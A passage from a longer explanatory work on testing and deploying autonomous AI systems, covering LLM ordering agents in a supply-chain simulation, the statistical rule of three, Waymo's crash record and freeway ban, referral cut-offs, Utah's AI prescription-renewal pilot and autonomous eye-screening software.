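Long and colleagues argue that a system with low average costs is still unusable if it sometimes orders wildly. Their argument is convincing for GPT-5 mini but less so for Qwen-3 4B. Their reported savings imply that the student teams' costs averaged roughly 6,000 to 7,000. Qwen's worst run cost less than half that, while GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than the average student team. At least in this simulation, a company that can afford its current planners' average costs could also afford Qwen's bad runs.

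The variation grew as orders moved up the chain. The retailer might order slightly more on one run than on another. The wholesaler then runs low and orders extra, and because orders take two weeks to arrive, it may order again before the first shipment comes. A small difference at the retailer becomes a large one at the factory. The difference also grows from week to week, because each unusual order leaves too much or too little stock for the next decision. The product rule understates this compounding because it assumes that an error on one step doesn't make later errors more likely.

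The researchers had each agent produce 10 or 100 answers and used the most common one, but the runs varied about as much as before. The agents had systematic faults, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and failing to account for goods already on the way, and a majority vote can't remove such faults.

A fixed budget, which stopped agents from placing huge panic orders, worked better. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, and reduced Llama's variation between runs by about a fifth. The budget is an operating limit, as described earlier, and a company can impose one without understanding why the agent goes wrong.

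Reliability improved most when models were trained further on simulated supply chains, with rewards based on the whole chain's costs. Few companies could copy this easily, because they would need a model they can retrain and cost data from their suppliers and customers. The models in the study were small or fairly old, and stronger ones may order more steadily. A company can test a stronger model by running it 30 times on the same few months of past demand and looking at the worst run as well as the average.

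## Showing that serious errors are rare enough on the road

A company that runs an ordering agent 30 times without a disaster has shown only that disasters happen in fewer than about one run in ten. Showing that serious errors are much rarer than that takes far more trials. Waymo's taxis have driven enough miles on city streets to show that injuries are rare enough there, but not enough to show the same for deaths. They haven't shown it for freeways either, and California withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways in November 2026.

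### The rule of three

By the product rule, a system with the same chance p of a serious error on each of n independent trials has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making none. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against a high p. At 95% confidence, the usual standard, a clean record rules out every p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains solves

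(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 trials without an error, the error rate is probably below 10%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%.

In the earlier drug example, the hospital could tolerate severe errors in about 0.33% of prescriptions. Showing that a system meets this limit would take about 900 prescriptions in a row without a severe error. With one severe error, it would take about 1,400, because the upper limit on the error rate is then about 4.7/n, where n is the number of prescriptions. Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A single aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years, so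 engineers have to base their case on the design instead.

The rule also holds only if the trials resemble later use. For example, a clean record on 900 healthy adults is weak evidence about children with kidney disease.

### Why test drives can't prove that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show that their rate was no higher, and stronger claims would take much more driving to prove.

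| What the test should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The cars' rate is no higher than people's, if the cars have a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| What the cars' rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The cars are safer than people, if they are in fact 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

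Proving an improvement takes so long because luck can hide a small difference. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 2.4. Nobody could distinguish those rates with one test of that length. Over 11 billion miles, the expected numbers are about 120 and 96, and luck alone would rarely produce such a gap. A large improvement is much easier to prove. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of 600 million miles would have a roughly 85% chance of showing they were safer.

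By 2015, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven itself only about 1.3 million miles, with trained staff ready to take over. It had been in 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. That record is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 0.2 to 5.6 injury crashes per million miles. The human rate was 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, so the cars could have been several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

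Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other methods, such as simulation, along with pilot projects and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Regulators therefore had to let some of the cars onto the road before anyone knew how often they would cause fatal crashes.

### What Waymo's record shows

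By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes, roughly | Crashes expected of people, roughly |
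|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

Luck can't explain these differences. With only three serious crashes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as almost nine over the same distance, but that would still be about 85% below the benchmark.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of their total injury crashes, compared with 169 expected of human drivers. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so in some of the rear-end crashes a person presumably drove into the back of a taxi.

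A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to be hurt, but this can explain only a small part of the difference in injury figures. Airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they opened fell by the same 82%.

### How Waymo built the human benchmark

The percentages depend on the accuracy of the human figures behind them. Waymo's researchers took the human figures from police crash reports and official traffic estimates for the counties where the taxis run. They included only passenger vehicles on the types of road the taxis use, and left out freeways. They also counted the vehicles involved in crashes, rather than the crashes themselves. A crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by miles would have made human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

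The researchers then made two adjustments. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate because, by a government estimate, people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the second adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower instead of 82%. The researchers did not adjust the human figures for airbags and serious injuries for underreporting, which if anything makes human drivers look safer.

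Location matters even more. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers crash so much more in San Francisco.

Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. That suits a regulator who wants to know whether the taxis make the roads safer, because it reflects how people really drive. It is less useful to a sober person with a new car who is deciding whether to take a taxi. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re comes closer to answering that person's question. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years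 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than cars of all ages.

Waymo did the main analysis itself. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires from every company that runs automated cars, so Waymo would find it hard to leave out a serious crash. However, Waymo still chose how to build the benchmark.

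Outside experts have praised Waymo for publishing its data more than they have confirmed its results. David Zuby, chief research officer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says in a comment on Waymo's site that the data will support independent research, and he hopes other companies will follow. According to Quartz's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, critics want more independent evaluations, and analysts pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that severe crashes are still few.

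These criticisms are fair, but even if the human benchmark for injuries were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than the corrected benchmark.

### What is still unknown about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It counts fatal crashes as serious ones, so at most about three of its crashes can have been fatal, not counting any for which it couldn't get a police report.

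At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it covers freeways, country roads, trucks and motorcycles.

Deaths have probably dropped along with serious injuries, because the two share many causes, such as speeding and drunk driving. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, simulating past human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make. A fault that is rare but usually fatal could also be missing from a record with only three serious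 crashes.

### Old miles and new software

Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher who wants robotaxis to be far safer than human drivers, also doubts that past miles prove much about today's cars. He told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's taxis may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Waymo combines all its software versions in one figure. It replies that researchers have long done this with other safety technology, and that recent miles weigh more in the figure because the fleet has grown.

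However, a combined figure can hide a bad update. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove ten million miles before anyone noticed, the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

The rarer a type of harm is, the longer it takes to show that a new version of the driving software causes it less often than human drivers do. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in early 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about three, so a version as bad as human drivers would soon be noticeable. By the rule of three, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or three and a half weeks, to establish that its serious crash rate was below the human benchmark. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles, or more than 15 months. Waymo changed its software at least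 twice between June and November 2026 for safety recalls alone, so no version is likely to stay in use long enough to establish this for deaths.

Miles driven with older software are still useful evidence when an update changes little. A version that is better at recognising traffic cones probably brakes for pedestrians much as before. But the company has to show this with its own tests before release, because the crash record can't show it.

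Updates meant to fix a problem can also fail. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company updated the software in late 2025. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, and most of the violations had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

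### The freeway ban

The freeway problem followed the same pattern. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, and by 29 June it had updated all its driverless cars. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, though Sataua dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July.

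The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, a car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for instance while workers clear debris (Hogan). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the taxi to slow it down.

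California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults. Waymo then paused driverless freeway operations in its other markets too.

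Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls that seem to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November. The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo issued it after a collision in which a car followed an officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer. The company finished updating the cars to fix that fault on 6 November.

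California withdrew permission only for freeways, which Waymo's safety record doesn't cover, so the ban and the record don't contradict each other. Waymo left freeways out of the human benchmark and says it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. Its 82% reduction is therefore evidence about city streets.

Crash rates might not have revealed the problem even if they had covered freeways, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. But 11 incidents without a collision are weak evidence of safety. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, the chance of a collision in each incident could still be as high as 24%. The true upper limit is higher, because three of the cars entered the same closure on the same day and so were hardly independent.

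The regulator had good reason not to wait for a crash. Construction workers could have been hurt, a previous fix had failed, and banning Waymo only from freeways left its city service running. But the ban may have downsides that nobody can measure yet. Some passengers will instead travel by freeway with human drivers, who also drive into closed lanes, and the department's public statement didn't compare Waymo with them.

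### The people behind the cars

Reimer also objects to the word "autonomous". He told Sataua that the taxis are highly automated but rely on "a lot of human components behind the scenes". The cars' decisions are still autonomous in the sense used here, but the safety record covers cars supported by remote staff, so it can't show how safe the cars would be alone.

Waymo says remote help has been part of its design from the start and is one reason it could expand safely. An outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. After the incidents in spring 2026, Waymo gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a freeway construction zone.

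Waymo hasn't disclosed how often its cars ask for help. If a car asks once in 10,000 miles, the staff who help matter mainly in unusual situations. If it asks every few miles, the company would need far more staff as the fleet grows, and a shortage could make the taxis less safe or leave them stuck. The rate also matters when many cars need help at once, as they might if a power cut put out a city's traffic lights. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo's cars stopping at intersections during a power cut.

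### Why taxis could go first

Waymo could let software drive its taxis in cities partly because their operating limits were narrow enough to study and change. The taxis drive on mapped roads in particular cities, so the company could compare them with human drivers on the same kinds of road. California could also ban them from freeways without stopping the service, which gives more than half a million rides a week nationwide.

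The harm is also easy to count. A crash leaves damage, and often a police report, so researchers can compare human drivers with driverless cars. Operators must report crashes, which makes the count harder to manipulate, but regulators also need to trust what operators send them. In October 2023, a driverless car run by another operator, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a different car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage. Waymo kept its permission to drive in cities in 2026, when its incidents involved closed lanes and no injuries.

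Waymo expanded in stages, as some medical pilot programs do. It tests on closed courses first, then on public roads. Its cars had driven on California freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. During the ban, it has kept testing there with specialists in the car.

Gradual expansion limits how many people a fault can hurt, but it can't reveal every fault in advance. If a car meets a confusing lane closure once in a million freeway miles on average, a test of 500,000 miles has a 61% chance of never including one. A fault in how the car handles such closures would then appear only after the service has grown, so the operator has to keep counting errors after release and be ready to withdraw the cars.

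A bank could also start within narrow limits and expand gradually, but it would struggle to count its errors because it doesn't normally learn whether the customers it refused would have repaid.

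## Giving the system only some of the cases in medicine

An AI system that is wrong on one case in ten may still be fit to decide many cases alone, if it can identify the ones it is likely to get wrong and pass them to a person. Primary care clinics have used software this way since 2018 to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. It works there mainly because the software's only independent decision is that a patient can wait a year for the next check. Utah is trying the same approach with repeat prescriptions, but seven months after the launch doctors were still approving every renewal.

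### When to refer a case

Operating limits fix in advance which cases a system may decide. Within those limits, referral passes the doubtful cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself.

C. K. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a machine should decline to decide. Suppose that an error costs L, that a person's review costs r, and that the reviewer is always right. If the system has a chance q of being wrong about a case, letting it decide costs q × L on average, and referring the case costs r. The system should therefore refer the case when

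q > r/L

In the earlier refund example, an error cost $40 and a person's decision cost $5 more than the machine's, so the shop should refer a refund to a person when the machine's chance of error is more than 12.5%. In the drug example, the figures were $20,000 and $30, so the cut-off is 0.15%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer errs at rate h, the cut-off rises to h + r/L, which is the break-even rule applied to one case at a time. Here h must be the reviewer's error rate on the referred cases, which may be hard for people too.

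Chow's rule needs calibrated estimates of q, but even a rough cut-off helps only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the shop's system gets 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong, and the shop refers the 300 that the system is least confident about to a person. If the system's confidence is a good guide to its errors, the other 700 refunds might contain only 14 errors, or 2%. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, they would contain about 70, the same 10% as before.

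| Who decides the 1,000 refunds | Errors left | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides all | 100 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Employees decide all | 0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Employees decide 300, good discrimination | 14 | $560 | $1,500 | $2,060 |
| Employees decide 300, no discrimination | 70 | $2,800 | $1,500 | $4,300 |

Referring some refunds to employees halves the shop's costs if the system is good at separating its correct decisions from its mistakes. Otherwise, employees spend most of their time on refunds the system had got right, and referral costs more than letting the system decide everything.

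To find the 700, the shop can rank its test cases by confidence and work out the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Plotted on a graph, these rates form the curve of error against coverage. In the example, the error rate is 2% at 70% coverage and 10% when the system decides every case. For a system with no discrimination, the curve is a flat line at 10%. A shop that can tolerate a 2% error rate chooses the highest coverage at which the curve is no higher than 2%.

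### What a guarantee covers

A cut-off that looks right on test cases may be wrong in use, partly because test results depend on chance. With 14 errors in 700 decisions, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.3%. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to choose a cut-off that allows for this uncertainty.

The shop collects n cases with known answers that nobody used to train the system, and sets the highest share of cases, α, that the system may decide wrongly. It then lowers the confidence cut-off as far as it can while keeping

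(wrong decisions + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

A referred case never counts as a wrong decision. With 1,000 cases and an allowed error rate (α) of 2%, the system can make up to 19 wrong decisions at the chosen cut-off. With fewer than 49 cases, no cut-off meets this limit, and the system has to refer everything. The method works for any model, however badly calibrated, though a poor one will refer most of its cases.

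Under the guarantee, the chance that the system decides the next case and gets it wrong is at most 2%. Because that is 2% of all the cases that arrive, a system that decides only 70% of them could get nearly 3% of its own decisions wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all customers and over the different sets of test cases the shop might have collected. If every error fell on the same tenth of customers, the system could get 20% of their cases wrong without breaking the guarantee.

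The limit on errors no longer holds if the model is replaced or if new cases stop resembling the test cases, for instance because a hospital opens a children's ward or customers learn which answers get a refund. The limit also depends on the quality of the answer key. If the "right" answers are one doctor's opinions, the method limits how often the system disagrees with that doctor. Utah's pilot shows that this can be very different from limiting errors.

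### How Utah's pilot refers cases

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The state can temporarily waive its rules for AI companies that accept supervision. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot originally covered 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

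Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the system compares the label with a national pharmacy database. The system then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. The case goes to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if there are signs of a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

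Some of these triggers are fixed rules that apply however confident the system is. This helps because a rule about conflicting doses can stop a renewal that the system would have approved with complete confidence. The agreement also mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but gives no figures for them. It lists measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

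Doctors' involvement is meant to shrink in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the renewal takes effect at once and a doctor reviews it afterwards. In the third, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals. Only the second and third phases involve autonomous decisions, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported seven months after the launch that the pilot hadn't reached them. In July, the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

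### Whether a disagreement is an error

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce the following counts.

| The system's choice | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information |
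| Refer (280) | 193 | 87, where the doctor found the referral too cautious |

These figures are fairly good evidence that the system can tell doubtful requests from simple ones. The first doctor judged that 69% of the referred requests needed a doctor, compared with 9% of those the system would have renewed. The system referred about three quarters of all the requests that needed a doctor. However, the doctors may have known which requests the system had flagged as doubtful, and that could have influenced their judgements.

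The sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare notes. The results probably cover at most 250 patients, because the first phase was designed for that many and was still running after the results came out. Some patients renewed several drugs, so there may have been more requests than patients. If there were 250 requests, the system recommended about 180 renewals, and the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

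TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9% of cases, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results, and hadn't found the renewal to be wrong. The 9% is therefore not the system's error rate. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and disagreed with the first in most of them. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

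The 97% figure favours the system, however, because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases and could therefore raise the figure but not lower it. If the second doctor had also checked the approved renewals and queried 9% of them, only about 83% of the recommendations would have had both doctors' support.

The system and the doctors can also agree on a wrong decision, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention that she has developed kidney disease, the system and both doctors can approve the same harmful renewal, which would count as a success in the pilot. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, made this point at a meeting in May. The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

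The share of renewals that were actually wrong could therefore be below 3% or above 9%. To find out, the state could draw a random sample of renewals, obtain the patients' full records and new lab tests, and have outside doctors judge each case without seeing what the system recommended.

The errors so far seem to have been mild. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk of every disagreement as somewhere from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A doctor could stop any renewal during that period, so these results can't show what would have happened without one. Outside testers also found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system, according to the same page.

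Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it had been too cautious about, which would raise its coverage. The extra renewals would all come from requests the system was unsure about, and doctors thought referral was right for 69% of those. Unless the system gets better at telling those requests apart, agreement would fall as coverage rose. The state's AI office has said it isn't in a hurry to make the system less cautious.

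### The 99.2% match

Before the launch, Doctronic reported a much higher figure. A state spokesperson told Axios in *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) that the system's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Readers could infer that performance fell from 99% to 91% once real patients used the system.

The two figures measure different things. According to the company's proposal, which is attached to the agreement, the 99.2% comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The study compared treatment plans for new complaints and did not cover renewals. In the same visits, the system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's only 81% of the time. Plans can match even when diagnoses differ, since a doctor may advise rest and fluids for several illnesses. Company scientists wrote the study, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that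 nobody had reviewed it independently.

The study gives another reason not to treat disagreement as error. Experts reviewed the visits in which the two diagnoses differed and judged the system's diagnosis better in 36.1% of them.

### What the medical board objected to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and called for its immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. The board argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. He was particularly worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

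The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed and that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That review answers the objection only for the first phase, and the board's argument is about the later ones. In May, the members present voted unanimously to adopt the letter. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June with similar concerns.

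The dispute is partly about the system's pharmacy database, which lists the drugs a patient has collected but not her lab results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that ordinary renewals often rely on no better information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's authorisation. The office therefore decided that Doctronic should encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or see a doctor by video. It noted that 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

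It is right to compare the system with current practice, but nobody has measured how well doctors handle prescription renewals. The office concedes that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, and that past records matter most in long-term illness.

Its defence is weaker where the memo says that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine lab tests. The list attached to the agreement includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid. Doctors normally monitor both with blood tests, and the memo itself names kidney tests as relevant to metformin.

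The objections changed the pilot. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has since taken it off the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the office proposed that the system ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations, and refer any patient who answers yes to any of these questions. Patients taking these drugs would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. This is a sensible use of referral because it sends people the cases where an error would do the most harm, even if the system is confident. In Chow's rule, greater harm from an error means a higher L, which lowers the cut-off for referral.

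Referral can also have an effect that the rule leaves out. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, and then check for other problems, according to Stanford Law School's summary of an article by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy. Even a correct renewal can remove that visit.

### What the review gates can show

Utah has since approved other pilots. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes one by Nolla Health, whose AI began writing new prescriptions for acne in October. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

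By the rule of three, even a perfect record at these gates would leave room for a fair number of errors.

| Pilot | Point reached without an error | Highest error rate the record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla | 100 patients, end of prior approval | 3% |
| Nolla | 500 patients, end of full review | 0.6% |
| Doctronic | 250 patients, end of prior approval | 1.2% |
| Doctronic | 1,250 patients, end of full review | 0.24% |

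These are the best possible results, and they assume one prescription per patient. If Doctronic's system recommends renewal for only 72% of its 250 patients, the first gate tests about 180 renewals, and the limit is 1.7%. Neither doctor supported 3% of the system's recommendations. If those were all errors, there would be about five in 180, and the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

In the earlier drug example, a hospital could tolerate severe errors in about 0.33% of prescriptions. Passing Doctronic's first gate can't show that a system meets this limit, but passing both gates could, if doctors found no severe errors. But the second gate comes after patients have received their drugs, so for about 1,000 people the state would be relying on doctors to spot a mistake before it did harm. That is easier with a drug that acts slowly than with a blood thinner.

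Nolla's smaller gate is easier to defend than it looks, because a poor choice of acne cream usually does little harm and a patient can stop using it. An error rate of 3% may well be tolerable. But Nolla's AI has to choose a treatment for a patient who may never have had one, while Doctronic's continues a treatment a doctor chose.

Once doctors stop reviewing every renewal, checking a sample is a weak safeguard against rare errors. Suppose Doctronic's system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes a severe error in one of every 1,000. Doctors who review a random 5% of the renewals have a 60% chance of seeing none of that month's ten errors. They would do better to review more of the renewals for high-risk drugs and fewer of those for vitamins, which the system also renews.

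These gates may soon apply to many more systems. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists two more pilots, by Legion and August AI, and the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals.

### Why eye screening could go first

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared software called IDx-DR to screen adults for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A nurse or assistant at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye doctor or recommends another test in 12 months, and no specialist looks at the photographs first.

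The clearance was based on *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which ran at ten clinics. The software gave a result for 819 patients, and experts at a separate centre judged who had more than mild disease.

| | More than mild disease | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
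| Software refers the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software says to return in a year | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The software was wrong about 90 patients (11%) and missed 25 (13%) of the 198 who had the disease. It looks no better than the bank's loan system on error rate alone.

But the two kinds of error have very different consequences. If the software refers a patient unnecessarily, an eye doctor examines them and finds nothing serious. Only the decision to wait a year takes effect without a specialist, and 25 of those 581 decisions (4.3%) were wrong. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, rather than the trial's 24%, about 1.5% of those decisions would be wrong. The software also gives no result when the photographs are poor, which happened with about 4% of patients in the trial.

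A missed patient usually gets another chance to be diagnosed, because the disease tends to progress slowly and the clinic repeats the test every year. If each test independently missed 13% of cases, two tests in a row would both miss under 2% of them. The real figure is probably higher, since an eye that is hard to read one year may be hard to read the next. Repeat testing also helps only patients who come back.

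The strongest reason for the clearance is that many patients had no examination. The FDA said at the time that about half of Americans with diabetes didn't see an eye doctor every year. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. If eye doctors never missed a case but saw only half the patients, they would find 50. Software that tested everyone during ordinary appointments would find about 87, and it would still find more than the doctors if it reached only 58% of patients. Eye doctors do miss cases, so they would find fewer than 50 and the software's advantage would be larger.

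A later trial supports the assumption about reach. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to a test by the software at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group had the examination, compared with 22% in the second. However, only 64% of those with an abnormal result then went to an eye doctor, so a correct referral by the software may still not save a patient's sight.

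The prescription pilot lacks most of these protections. Doctronic's system refers uncertain requests, but the decision it would make alone is to supply a drug, and a wrong renewal can do harm within weeks. The pilot is most like the earlier example for patients who would otherwise go without treatment. In its memo, the state cites an estimate that missed medication contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year, but it has no firm evidence yet that the pilot reduces missed doses.

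Eye screening by software has spread slowly in the United States despite its early start. The FDA has cleared rivals to IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Yet *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports only about 15,000 claims for such tests up to the middle of 2023, though some 38 million people in the country have diabetes. The database doesn't cover every patient, but use was clearly small. Scotland has gone further with older software. Since the early 2010s, its national programme has used software to set aside photographs with no sign of disease, so that people grade only the rest.

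### Normal chest X-rays

Software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist divides the work in the same way. It issues a report when it is very confident that an image is normal, and refers every other image to a radiologist. In 2022, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, became the first such product to receive European certification. The FDA had cleared no equivalent by 2025, although it had cleared many programs that point out possible problems to a radiologist.

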